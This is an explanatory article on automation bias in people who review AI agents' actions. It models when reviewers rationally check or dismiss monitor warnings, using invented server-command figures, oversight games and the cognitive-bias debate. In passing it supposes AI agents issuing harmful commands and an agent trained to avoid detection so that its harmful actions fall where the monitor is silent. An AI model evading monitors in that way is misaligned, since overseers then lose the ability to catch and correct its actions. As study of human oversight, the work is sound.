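# Automation bias and how human reviewers of AI respond to warnings

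## What human reviewers of AI do, and what automation bias is

Many plans for the safe use of artificial intelligence rely on a reviewer, a person who can approve, correct or stop what an AI system outputs or does. One example is a software developer who tells an AI agent (a program that carries out a task by issuing its own commands to a computer) to free some space on a company server. The agent generates a command that would delete a folder named "old-exports". Before the command runs, a box appears on the developer's screen with two buttons, allow and refuse. This box is an approval prompt, a request to permit an action, shown whether or not anything suggests danger. A second program, a monitor, compares each command with the state of the server and prints a red line under this one: "Another program wrote to this folder an hour ago." The red line is a warning, a signal that a particular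 output or action may be wrong or harmful.

The approval prompt appears every time, so the developer learns nothing about the command from it. The warning is informative, but it protects the server only if the developer reads it, believes it, looks inside the folder and sees the mistake. One of the main reasons these steps fail is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of looking for evidence oneself.

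### The reviewer's job

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, observe that the concept of oversight still lacks a common foundation, and they propose defining it as monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means checking the system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening means acting on the results, such as by correcting an output, halting a process or passing the case to someone else. They treat warning systems as optional technology that supports the overseer. They also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient, from slower kinds, such as a designer watching for declining accuracy over many cases and then retraining the system.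 Under this distinction, the developer at the approval prompt is doing real-time oversight.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a reviewer reduces risk only under four conditions. The developer needs causal power, which here means a working refuse button; epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the server to see that the deletion is a mistake; self-control, which includes the ability to stay attentive; and fitting intentions, a wish to prevent the harm. Their example of failing self-control is a job overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so dull that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander. A warning can restore attention and supply some of the missing knowledge, but it can't help a reviewer whose refuse button doesn't work.

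A few quantities describe how well the arrangement works. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are harmful or wrong before anyone takes a warning into account. A false alarm is a warning on an output that is in fact acceptable. The catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong outputs that a reviewer stops or corrects. Some invented figures for the developer show how these fit together. Say the agent issues 1,000 commands in a month:

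| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Acceptable commands | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| All commands | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The base rate of harmful commands is 2%. The monitor flags 16 of the 20 harmful commands, but 98 of its 114 warnings are false alarms because acceptable commands are so much more numerous. If the developer stops 11 of the 16 flagged harmful commands and 1 of the 4 unflagged ones, the catch rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

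Compliance means acting when a warning appears, and reliance means not acting when none does. A developer who complied and relied perfectly would stop every flagged command and never look at the others. This would give a catch rate of 80% but also block 98 commands that were fine.

### Omission errors and commission errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, her final report on a research programme for NASA. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, one of the four unflagged harmful commands might copy a file of passwords into a public folder. The developer can see the full command, but the monitor shows no warning, so the developer clicks allow. A commission error happens when a person follows a system's wrong output despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, the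 agent might describe "old-exports" as a folder of outdated files, and the developer might approve the deletion even though the list beside the description shows today's date on half the files.

Skitka's wording does not specify how a person comes to make a commission error. Some people may act without looking at the other information, while others may look at it and discount it. Any remedy has to account for both cases, since a clearer display of the file dates helps only if the developer had not seen them.

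In Skitka's simulated cockpit, one automated aid gave both the alerts and the recommendations, but the developer faces two automated systems, the agent and the monitor, which can disagree. A developer who approves the deletion despite a sound warning follows the agent against the evidence. Refusing a harmless command because of a false alarm, despite proof on the same screen that the command is harmless, means following the monitor against the evidence. Both are commission errors, so knowing that a reviewer is prone to automation bias is not enough to predict whether the reviewer will heed or dismiss a warning.

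### From control rooms to cockpits

The worry about people who supervise machines began in industrial process control. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) discussed how automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. Her first irony, as restated in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. The operator is there to handle abnormal conditions, which take more skill than routine ones. But people come to understand a process mainly by running it and seeing the results, and an operator whose plant runs itself gets little of that practice.

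Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens (quoted in a 2020 blog commentary also titled *Ironies of automation*). Sterz and colleagues point to a similar predicament in AI, where developers build many systems to outperform human experts because those experts are imperfect, and the same experts then oversee the systems.

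The term "automation bias" comes from aviation psychology. Skitka's NASA report introduces it as a label that her group at the University of Illinois at Chicago had been using in its work with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. Sterz and colleagues take their definition from Mosier and Skitka, who described people using an automated result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Some web pages credit Bainbridge with the term, but she described the operator's predicament more than a decade before the term appeared.

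Investigators had attributed many aviation accidents to human error, so the industry and the safety agencies pushed to automate flight systems. Computers calculated fuel-efficient paths, detected anomalies and flew the aircraft. Skitka did not dispute that the aids were generally accurate and that aeroplanes flew safely with them, but she was concerned that a device meant to reduce human error could create new kinds of it. In flight-simulation experiments, students with an automated aid missed events that students without one caught.

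### Too much trust and too little

People can rely on automation too little as well as too much. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is overreliance that leads to monitoring failures or biased decisions, from disuse, which is the neglect of automation that would have helped. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. The developer who has dismissed 98 of them has an understandable reason to dismiss the next warning, even if it doesn't justify doing so.

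Complacency is a form of misuse in which the reviewer monitors too little. For example, the developer answers e-mail while the agent works and glances at the prompts without taking them in. Automation bias, in the narrower sense, concerns the decision. A developer may read the prompt carefully but rely on the agent's description of the folder instead of looking inside. The two are hard to distinguish in practice, because either could cause the developer to miss a password file.

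Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, centred their account on this overlap. They argued that automation bias, which researchers had treated as a special case of biased decision-making, also depends on the attention processes behind complacency, and that both arise from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for attention. On their reading of the evidence, automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. If they are right about attention, a reviewer can make these errors just from being busy, without having an exaggerated opinion of the machine.

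Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people make too little use of good advice from an automated system. Sterz and colleagues describe people who trust an AI system too little, or their own abilities too much, and therefore override outputs that were accurate or fair. A developer who saw the agent make a bad mistake yesterday might refuse its correct clean-up command today, delete files by hand and remove the wrong ones. The catch rate can't be the only measure of a reviewer, because anyone can catch 100% of harmful commands by refusing everything. Gaube and colleagues call their most demanding standard of oversight synergy. To meet it, reviewers must correct erroneous outputs and leave good ones alone reliably enough that person and system together do better than either would separately.

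Sterz and colleagues judge the results of research on human oversight to be mixed. They cite cases in which human operators identified the errors of automated systems and others in which the operators did not.

### Automation bias with AI tools

Much of the early research used aids that would not be called AI today. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts, that the earlier findings also apply to AI. They cite evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and note that evidence from tasks done with generative AI has accumulated since the previous edition in January 2025. In one study they describe, people wrote with the help of a chatbot, and both the opinions in the text and the writers' own opinions shifted towards those the model had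 suggested.

The largest experiment that Bengio and colleagues discuss had 2,784 participants, who annotated material with the help of suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. Bengio and colleagues present this as a case of people's preference for mental shortcuts, which they call a strong predictor of automation bias. The effort result does not prove an error of judgement, though, because a sensible person would also make fewer corrections when each one took more effort, provided the mistakes mattered little. To call the behaviour a bias, one has to know how much a missed error would have mattered and what the participants had reason to believe about the suggestions. The link with attitudes is more suggestive of bias, because a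 general liking for AI is poor evidence about whether a particular suggestion is right.

According to the same review, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI support had dropped by about 6% three months after they began working with it, which is relevant to Bainbridge's argument about lost practice. This is a loss of skill rather than automation bias, but the two can compound each other, because a reviewer who has become worse at spotting tumours is less able to catch one that the system misses.

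Bengio and colleagues caution that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people must answer for their decisions. They add that researchers have little access to data on how people use AI systems in practice, and that few studies follow the same users over long periods. The choice of participants also matters. A person who annotates text or drafts an essay with an AI tool wants to finish the work, whereas Gaube and colleagues hold that oversight requires someone explicitly assigned to the role and trained for it. Such a person might look harder for errors, but might also become less careful after hundreds of uneventful approvals.

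Models of oversight often assume a rational reviewer, who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule (the formula for how far new evidence should move a probability) and checks whenever the expected loss outweighs the time and effort of checking. Real people could depart from this model at any point between the red line and the refuse button. They may fail to notice the warning because of habituation, a weakening response to a repeated signal. If they do notice it, they may under-respond, which means changing their belief less than Bayes' rule requires. Even if they believe the warning, they may not open the folder, or may open it and overlook the files with today's date. Some of these departures may be cognitive illusions, systematic errors of judgement that can persist even when people know they are errors. In that case, telling reviewers about them would not be enough.

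## How a rational reviewer would respond to a warning

Judging whether a reviewer was wrong to dismiss a warning requires knowing what a rational reviewer, who has no bias and reasons perfectly, would have done. In a simple model, even this reviewer lets some harmful outputs through and, under some conditions, ignores every warning.

### The chance of harm after a warning

Suppose the agent on the company server issues 10,000 commands over a longer period than the month in the earlier table, and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 1%. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful commands and 495 of the 9,900 safe ones.

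| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful commands | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe commands | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All commands | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 commands the developer sees underlined in red, 90 are harmful, so an underlined command has a 15.4% chance of being harmful. Of the 9,415 commands without a red line, 10 are harmful, so the chance is 0.11%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers from three rates, without the table. Let b be the base rate, H the hit rate (the share of harmful commands that the monitor flags, here 90%) and F the false-alarm rate (the share of safe commands that it flags, here 5%). Then:

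chance of harm after a warning = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

chance of harm without a warning = b(1 − H) / (b(1 − H) + (1 − b)(1 − F))

The rule is easier to use with odds. Before the warning, the odds of harm are 1 to 99. A warning multiplies them by H/F, which is 18 here, giving odds of 18 to 99, or a probability of 15.4%, as before. H/F measures how much a warning should change the developer's estimate, and the base rate sets the odds before the warning. The false-alarm rate of 5% is the share of harmless cases that trigger a warning. It is easily confused with the share of warnings that are false, which is 85% (495 of 585).

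### When a check is worth its cost

Let c be the loss from making a check, such as the minutes the developer spends looking inside a folder, and L the loss from a harmful command that nobody stops. If the chance of harm is p, the reviewer loses pL on average by skipping the check and always loses c by making it. A rational reviewer therefore checks when p exceeds c/L.

Meteorologists have used this rule for about a century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the model behind it to work by Ångström in 1922. For example, a road authority can pay to grit a road tonight, or save the money and suffer a larger loss if ice forms. Richardson derives the threshold by considering only nights with the same forecast probability and asking which choice is cheaper over many such nights. The threshold differs between users. Among the estimates he collects, the ratio of cost to loss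 is 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads, so at a 5% chance of damaging weather the raisin grower should act but the road authority should not. The rule requires, he says, that the stated probabilities match how often the event happens and that the user care only about average expense over the long run.

If a missed harmful command costs the company as much as 100 checks, then c = 1 and L = 100, and the threshold is 1%. Flagged commands are far more likely than that to be harmful and unflagged ones far less likely, so the developer checks all 585 flagged commands and skips the rest. If every check succeeds, the developer stops 90 harmful commands and misses 10. The checks cost 585 and the misses cost 1,000, for a total of 1,585. Finding the last 10 would take another 9,415 checks, which would cost 9,415 and save 1,000.

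Those 10 misses are omission errors, yet the developer reasoned correctly throughout.

Without the monitor, checking everything would cost 10,000, and so would checking nothing. A perfect monitor would reduce the cost to 100, saving 9,900. The imperfect monitor saves 8,415, or 85% of that. The example favors the monitor because the user's ratio of cost to loss equals the base rate. Richardson shows that a forecast is worth most to a user in that case, and that its value is then H minus F.

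### Rare harms and constant prompts

Now suppose only 1 command in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor is unchanged. A warning still multiplies the odds of harm by 18, but those odds start at 1 to 9,999, so the chance of harm after a warning is only about 0.18%. That is below the 1% threshold, so the rational developer ignores every warning. Checking them all would take about 500 checks per 10,000 commands and prevent an average loss of 90.

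The same warnings become worth checking once a missed harm is worse than the burden of about 557 checks. A command that wipes a customer database could easily be that harmful.

Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives the general condition. When harm is rarer than c/L, acting on warnings beats never acting only if:

H/F > (c/L) / (1 − c/L) × (1 − b)/b

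With 1 harmful command in 10,000, the right-hand side is 101, far more than the monitor's 18. To make its warnings worth heeding, the monitor's designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to below 0.9% without lowering the hit rate. With these stakes, the condition also limits the monitor to 90 warnings per harmful command. The monitor issues about 6 when 1% of commands are harmful, and about 500 when 1 in 10,000 is.

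Stephenson adds that an institution may have reason to heed more warnings than this, because it may care more about an unusually bad month than about its average loss. In his example, with 30 daily forecasts and protection that costs a tenth of the loss, a false-alarm rate of 8% gives the lowest average loss, but 23% gives the lowest loss in a bad month. A reviewer guarding against a single disaster could therefore sensibly act on warnings that someone minimising the average loss would dismiss.

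An approval prompt is the limiting case, with H and F both at 100%. Their ratio is 1, so the odds of harm are the same after the prompt as before it. The developer can still learn something by reading the command in the box, but reading it is itself a small check. At a base rate of 1%, the expected benefit of that check exactly equals the effort it takes, under the stakes above. If the effort were the same and the base rate any lower, a rational developer with nothing else to go on would click allow without reading.

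An ignored warning or a missed harm is therefore not enough to show bias. To tell whether the chance of harm was above the threshold when the developer clicked, an investigator would also need to know the base rate of harm, the monitor's hit and false-alarm rates, how burdensome a check is, and how bad a miss would be.

### Five assumptions

The prediction that the developer stops 90 of the 100 harmful commands depends on five assumptions:

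1. The reviewer reads each warning.
2. The reviewer knows how often warnings are right.
3. The reviewer updates beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. The reviewer checks whenever a check pays by the institution's stakes.
5. The reviewer finds the error when checking.

A developer who reads a random half of the warnings stops 45 harmful commands, as does one who reads them all but overlooks half of the errors when checking. But overlooking errors also halves the value of each check, which doubles the threshold to 2%.

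A false belief about a monitor's accuracy can do more damage than inattention. A developer whose last monitor was nearly always wrong might think that only 1 in 500 of a new monitor's warnings is right, and would then ignore all 585 of them. That response is rational given the belief, and showing the developer the new monitor's record should correct the belief.

Under-responding to a warning does not always change whether someone checks. A developer whose estimate rose from 1% to only 3% would still check, because 3% is above the threshold. An experiment that records only whether people check could therefore miss a sizeable under-response. If a missed harm cost 20 instead of 100, the threshold would be 5%, and the developer at 3% would not check, while the rational reviewer at 15.4% still would.

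The assumption that the reviewer shares the company's stakes may be the easiest to overlook. Suppose the company loses 100 from each missed harm but the developer personally loses only 5, perhaps through an awkward meeting and a lost afternoon. The developer's own threshold for acting is then 20%, above the 15.4% probability of harm after a warning. All 100 harmful commands go through, and the company loses 10,000 even though the developer weighed the evidence correctly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes something similar in code review, where skimming becomes rational once the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who means to be careful.

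Designers of approval systems often adopt these assumptions without stating them. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), the usual gate, which pauses an agent's risky actions until a person approves them, assumes a reviewer who is always available and reliable.

### The contextual-bandit oversight game

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models an AI and a human supervisor who each know something the other does not. A contextual bandit is a decision problem in which each round brings a new situation, and a choice affects that round's outcome but not which situation comes next.

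In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors show whether the shelf's bracket is sound or about to give way, but the floor operator cannot see this. The operator knows how she weighs speed against accidents, but the robot does not. The robot can play, which means going ahead, or ask. The operator can trust, which lets the action proceed, or oversee, which lets her halt it. She cannot stop the robot if it plays. The two share a single payoff, so neither can gain by misleading the other. In this example, asking lowers the payoff by 100 units and overseeing does not lower it, though the general model allows both to do so.

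For an operator who cares about accidents, a retrieval is worth 430 on average from a sound shelf and −840 from a failing one, while halting is worth 0. Beforehand, the chance of a failing bracket is 30%. Proceeding is then worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so an operator who knows only this lets the robot proceed. She would halt it if the chance were above about 34%, or 430/1,270. This is the c/L rule again, where c is the 430 given up by halting a retrieval from a sound shelf, and L is the 1,270 difference between +430 and −840.

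The outcome depends on how the operator interprets a request. Tong's "myopic" operator treats it as no evidence about the bracket, so her estimate that the bracket is failing stays at 30% and she trusts the robot. Since a request would carry a penalty of 100 and change nothing, the robot does best not to ask, and the stack falls. But if the operator and robot share the convention that the robot asks only when the bracket is failing, a request raises her estimate to 100%, and she halts the retrieval.

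The robot doesn't know whether its operator minds accidents enough to halt, and puts the chance at 50%. Asking is worthwhile once that chance is above 100/840, or about 12%. The 30% chance that the bracket is failing does not affect this threshold, because under the agreed arrangement the operator can tell from the request that it is failing. On average, the arrangement is worth 96 more per round than letting the robot always go ahead.

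Under the agreed arrangement, a request from the robot is a warning. If the robot asked about every retrieval, a request would be only an approval prompt. The operator's estimate would stay at 30%, and she would trust the robot every time. With Tong's figures, the gain of 96 would become a loss of 100 from asking a question that doesn't change her decision.

An operator who approves a request without scrutiny may therefore be right or wrong, depending on when the robot makes requests. Tong gives several reasons why an operator might not treat a request as evidence: the operator and the robot may not share an understanding of what it means, it may not be a credible signal, or the interface may fail to present it as one. An observer who saw only the operator's decision could not distinguish any of these from under-response.

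The myopic operator can learn from experience over repeated rounds, but only by having an accident. In the example, a failing bracket causes a toppled stack or a dropped item 90% of the time and a sound one never does, so after a single accident she can be sure the bracket is failing, information the robot had all along. Alternatively, the robot can keep asking when there is danger, even though she trusts it the first time, so that she acts on what she has learned from the next round onwards. Because the benefit comes a round late, this requires a somewhat higher chance that she minds accidents.

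Tong's results are mathematical and involve no human participants. The four moves come from an earlier paper, *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), whose model gives neither side private information. The human in that model cannot override an AI that plays, which is meant to represent settings where forced intervention would be impractical or impossible. When Overman and Bayati tested it on tasks such as granting access to a smart lock, a language model with 30 billion parameters played the human's role. Neither paper provides evidence about how people respond to a request from an AI.

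### Other models of the rational reviewer

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, drop the assumption that the reviewer shares the institution's stakes. Their worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, based on the worker's own gains and losses. In their main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution. They prove that the work can become worse for the institution after the AI arrives, even though the worker is rational and knows exactly how reliable the AI is. This happens with workers who are poor at spotting the AI's errors, because checking is not worth much effort to them. A small difference in ability can separate a worker who does the task by hand from one who delegates it.

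Huang and colleagues also drop the assumption that a check always finds the error. To show how real data could fit their model, they took one clinician's readings of 38 cases, with and without AI help, and inferred that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. They present this as an illustration, not a test of the model. The figure also depends on a strict standard that counts a reading as correct only if it matches the experts on all 14 conditions.

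In the c/L rule, the burden of a check is fixed. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) let it rise with the workload, because each minute spent on one draft delays every draft waiting behind it. In their worked example, making risky drafts more common lengthened the queue and raised the chance of error at which checking becomes worthwhile from about 11% to 33%. A rational reviewer would then pass a draft with a 30% chance of error without checking it, even though such drafts had become more common. This behavior is much like the complacency that Parasuraman and Manzey described, but it results from the delays alone, without any cognitive bias. A drop in checking during busy periods therefore does not show whether reviewers are complacent or responding rationally to the queue.

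A reviewer can also choose how long to look for errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search that takes 5 minutes on average to find an existing error, but may take much longer. If repairing an error takes 10 minutes and missing it wastes 600, checking takes more time than it saves on average when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, the reviewer should search for a while, then stop even though some risk remains. The search should get shorter as the AI improves.

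In the same model, a reviewer who misjudges the AI's error rate loses time overall. One who believes that the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of reviewing time per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted, provided that the true error rate is above roughly 8.5%. One who believes that it errs ten times too often loses only about 7 minutes, so it is safer to overestimate the error rate than to underestimate it. A low error rate is also hard to confirm. Lijo calculates that a reviewer would need to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. In an experiment with an AI as the reviewer, telling it that the drafts were ten times more accurate than they were led it to check 7 fewer of 9 figures. It then passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true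 rate. This result supports the model's logic but does not measure how people behave.

| | Reads each warning | Knows how often warnings are right | Updates by Bayes' rule | Uses the institution's stakes | Finds the error when checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong | Yes | Yes, if both sides understand when the robot asks | Yes, except that the myopic operator ignores the request | Yes, one shared payoff | No search needed; halting prevents the harm |
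| Huang and colleagues | No warnings in the model | Knows the AI's overall reliability | No signal to update on | No, the worker's own | Sometimes |
| Bartolucci and Vivo | Yes, through a quick look at each draft | Yes | Yes | Yes, including delays to other work | Sometimes |
| Lijo | No warnings in the model | Knows the AI's error rate, or misjudges it by a set factor | No signal to update on | Yes, including costs to others | More often with a longer search |

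What counts as a loss can matter as much as any of these entries. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often a person should confirm the steps of a multi-step agent, and it counts only the user's time as a loss. The paper mentions in its discussion that an agent can also permanently delete a file or send an e-mail to the wrong person. Including such losses would lower the threshold and justify more frequent checks.

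All of these models take the AI's rate of errors as given. In inspection games, an older branch of game theory, the inspected party instead adjusts to the inspector. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this idea to an AI that solves problems and a second AI that audits it, and describes the paradox of penalties. A heavier penalty for violations leads the auditor to check less often, while the rate of violations depends only on the auditor's payoffs. In laboratory experiments, inspectors do check less often when penalties rise, but offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. The developer can sensibly skip all 9,415 commands without a red line as long as the agent's mistakes are accidents. If training had taught the agent to avoid detection, harmful commands would be concentrated among the unflagged ones, and the developer would have to open some of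 those at random.

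## What behavioural economics objects to in the rational reviewer

A rational developer who sees a red line estimates the chance of harm at 15.4% and opens the folder if that is above the c/L threshold. Behavioural economists, who test economists' models of choice against what people do, have found a great deal of evidence that few people would arrive at 15.4%. Researchers still disagree about whether people would guess too high or too low, and about whether practice, clearer numbers or higher stakes would make their estimates more accurate.

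### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon raised this objection before most of the experiments were done. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that the rational agent of economics needs knowledge and computing power that no person has. He proposed a simpler agent, such as a house seller who sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it, without estimating every offer that might come later. The seller raises the price if acceptable offers come easily and lowers it if none come. Simon later called this satisficing. His broader term, bounded rationality, covers any sensible choice made with limited knowledge, time and computing power.

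A boundedly rational developer might open the folder whenever there is a red line and otherwise click allow. This rule needs no probabilities, yet it leads to exactly the same clicks as the rational model when 1% of commands are harmful and a miss is as bad as 100 checks. When only 1 command in 10,000 is harmful, the effort of checking outweighs the harm it prevents. How well the rule works therefore depends on the server as much as on the developer. *Cognitive Illusion Controversy*, a chapter on what this debate means for economists, concludes from Simon's view that researchers should study people's judgement under conditions like those in which they normally use it. The chapter also describes how economists came to equate bounded rationality with irrationality, which was not what Simon meant.

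### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

The confusion owes much to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who began studying judgement together around 1970. Kahneman's *Maps of Bounded Rationality* describes the subject of their research as intuitions, the thoughts and preferences that come to mind quickly and without much reflection.

One of Kahneman and Tversky's best-known problems concerns a hit-and-run accident involving a cab. In the city where it happened, 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and tests show that the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the cab was blue is only 41%, because there are so many green cabs to misidentify. The typical answer was 80%, which matches the witness's accuracy but ignores the mix of cabs. Giving the base rate, here the mix of cabs, too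 little weight or none is called base-rate neglect.

Experts also neglect base rates. Simply Psychology's *Base Rate Fallacy* describes a study in which Harvard clinicians interpreted a test result for a rare disease. 45% of them put the chance of disease at 95%, when the correct answer was about 2%. Kahneman and Tversky attributed base rate neglect to representativeness, a mental shortcut in which people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a typical case. A command underlined in red resembles a harmful command, no matter how rare harmful commands are. People do use base rates when they have no competing description, or when the statistic comes with a causal story.

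These results surprised psychologists. Gigerenzer, a German psychologist who became the programme's most persistent critic, points out in *The Bias Bias* that experimenters in the 1960s had concluded that people are fairly good intuitive statisticians. The main error they reported was under-response to evidence, the reverse of overreacting to a witness. In a typical experiment by Ward Edwards, the experimenter picks at random between two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue, and draws 12 chips, 8 of them red. The chance that it is the mostly red bag is 97%, but most people said between 70% and 80%. Edwards called this under-response conservatism.

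The two findings are compatible. In Edwards's experiment each bag was equally likely at the start, so a person who ignored the base rate would have lost nothing by it. The cab problem has a lopsided base rate and a single piece of vivid evidence. One formula can describe both errors:

odds after the warning = (odds before)^d × (H/F)^c

The exponent d is the weight a person gives to the base rate, and c is the weight they give to the warning. Under Bayes' rule, both equal 1. A d below 1 is base-rate neglect, and a c below 1 is conservatism. Someone who answers 75% in the poker-chip problem has a c of about a third.

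For the developer, the odds before a warning are 1 to 99 and H/F is 18. Suppose one developer ignores the base rate (d = 0) and another gives the warning half its proper weight (c = 0.5), so the warning multiplies the odds by 4.2 instead of 18.

| | Chance of harm after a warning | Checks if the threshold is 1% | Checks if it is 5% | Checks if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatism (c = 0.5) | 4.1% | Yes | No | No |
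| Bayes' rule | 15.4% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Base-rate neglect (d = 0) | 94.7% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At a threshold of 5%, conservatism makes the developer dismiss warnings worth checking, while at 20%, base-rate neglect makes them check warnings that aren't. The second error might even suit the employer. A developer with little to lose from missing a harmful command has a threshold of 20%. They ignore every warning when they reason correctly, but would stop 90 of the 100 harmful commands if they neglected the base rate.

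Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review of errors in probabilistic reasoning, a chapter in the *Handbook of Behavioral Economics*, uses a formula of this kind to compare decades of experiments. It finds that people on average give too little weight to both the evidence and the base rate. Whether their estimate ends up too high or too low depends on the relative size of the two errors. If a developer gives the warning half its weight, the estimate is too high when d is below about 0.69 and too low when d is above it. Knowing that people are biased is therefore not enough to predict whether a reviewer will overreact or underreact to a warning.

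Base-rate neglect also doesn't explain omission errors. A developer who ignored the base rate entirely would estimate a 9.5% chance of harm in a command with no red line, when the real chance is 0.11%, and would open every folder on the server. People who rely on a monitor's silence skip such checks. Perhaps silence gives them no vivid description to distract them from the base rate, or perhaps they aren't estimating a probability at all.

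### Whether knowing about an error removes it

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are the same length, but the one with outward-pointing fins looks longer than the one with inward-pointing fins. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal. Kahneman uses this illusion in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) to explain cognitive illusions. On his account, knowing that an intuition is mistaken does not make it go away, and nobody can question every thought, so the best one can do is learn to recognise situations where mistakes are likely and try harder to avoid them when the stakes are high.

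Gigerenzer, in *The Bias Bias*, breaks the case against human rationality into premises, one of which is that biases are as stubborn as visual illusions. Applied to a reviewer, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's judgements of probability depart from Bayes' rule in systematic ways.
2. The departures persist when people know about them and try to avoid them.
3. They are large enough to change decisions that matter.
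4. A model that assumes Bayes' rule will therefore mispredict what reviewers do, and telling reviewers about their errors won't fix it.

The first premise has the most support. The third depends on the threshold. The table shows that at 1%, a developer can misjudge the chance of harm by a factor of six and still do the right thing.

The comparison with the lines supports the second premise less than it seems to. Anyone who has measured the lines will say, if asked, that they are equal, even though they still look unequal. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had a similar experience with another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, which describes an outspoken young woman named Linda who cares about social justice. Most people say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gould knew the right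 answer and didn't give the wrong one, though he wrote that a small voice in his head kept insisting on it. A developer could likewise feel sure that an underlined command is dangerous, remember that only about 15 in 100 such commands are, and act on that figure. Whether people do this when no one has just told them the answer is an empirical question.

### Gigerenzer's objections and the 1996 exchange

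Gigerenzer (1991) disputed the first premise, arguing that most of the supposed errors do not violate probability theory. Some statisticians define probability as the frequency of an event in a long series, so in their view there is no correct probability that this one cab was blue or that Linda is a bank teller. He also argued that the errors often shrink or disappear when experimenters ask about frequencies.

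The developer's problem is easier when stated as counts. The counts already contain the base rate, so the developer only has to compare the 90 harmful flagged commands with all 585 flagged commands. In experiments that Gigerenzer published with Ulrich Hoffrage in 1995, people reasoned in line with Bayes' rule in 16% of problems stated as probabilities and 46% of those stated as counts.

Later results point the same way, though the gains can be smaller. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave students in Nairobi a problem about breast-cancer screening and a similar one about car accidents. In the screening problem, 1% of women have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive, so the chance of cancer after a positive test is 7.8%. When the problems gave probabilities, 11% of answers came within five percentage points of the right one,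 compared with 26% when they gave counts. The version with counts also included a diagram, so the counts may not explain all of the improvement. Simply Psychology mentions a 2017 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which counts helped but most people still failed.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answered that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position and that judgements of frequency also show large, systematic biases. Their own 1983 article had shown that asking about counts can reduce errors. When asked about percentages of men in a health survey, 65% of people judged it more common for a man to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When asked how many out of 100 men, only 25% did. But people still made large errors on another question about counts in the same article. One group estimated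 how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" appear in four pages of a novel, and another group estimated how many seven-letter words have "n" as their sixth letter. The second kind includes every word of the first kind, yet the typical estimates were 13.4 for "ing" and 4.7 for "n", because words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily.

Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, replied that he had never claimed that counts make every illusion disappear. He had proposed models that predict when judgements of frequency are accurate and when they aren't, whereas a heuristic such as representativeness, he argued, was too vague to predict anything in advance. This complaint is fair for warnings. Representativeness explains why a developer overreacts to a red line, but it doesn't predict by how much, and it does little to explain why another developer ignores the line.

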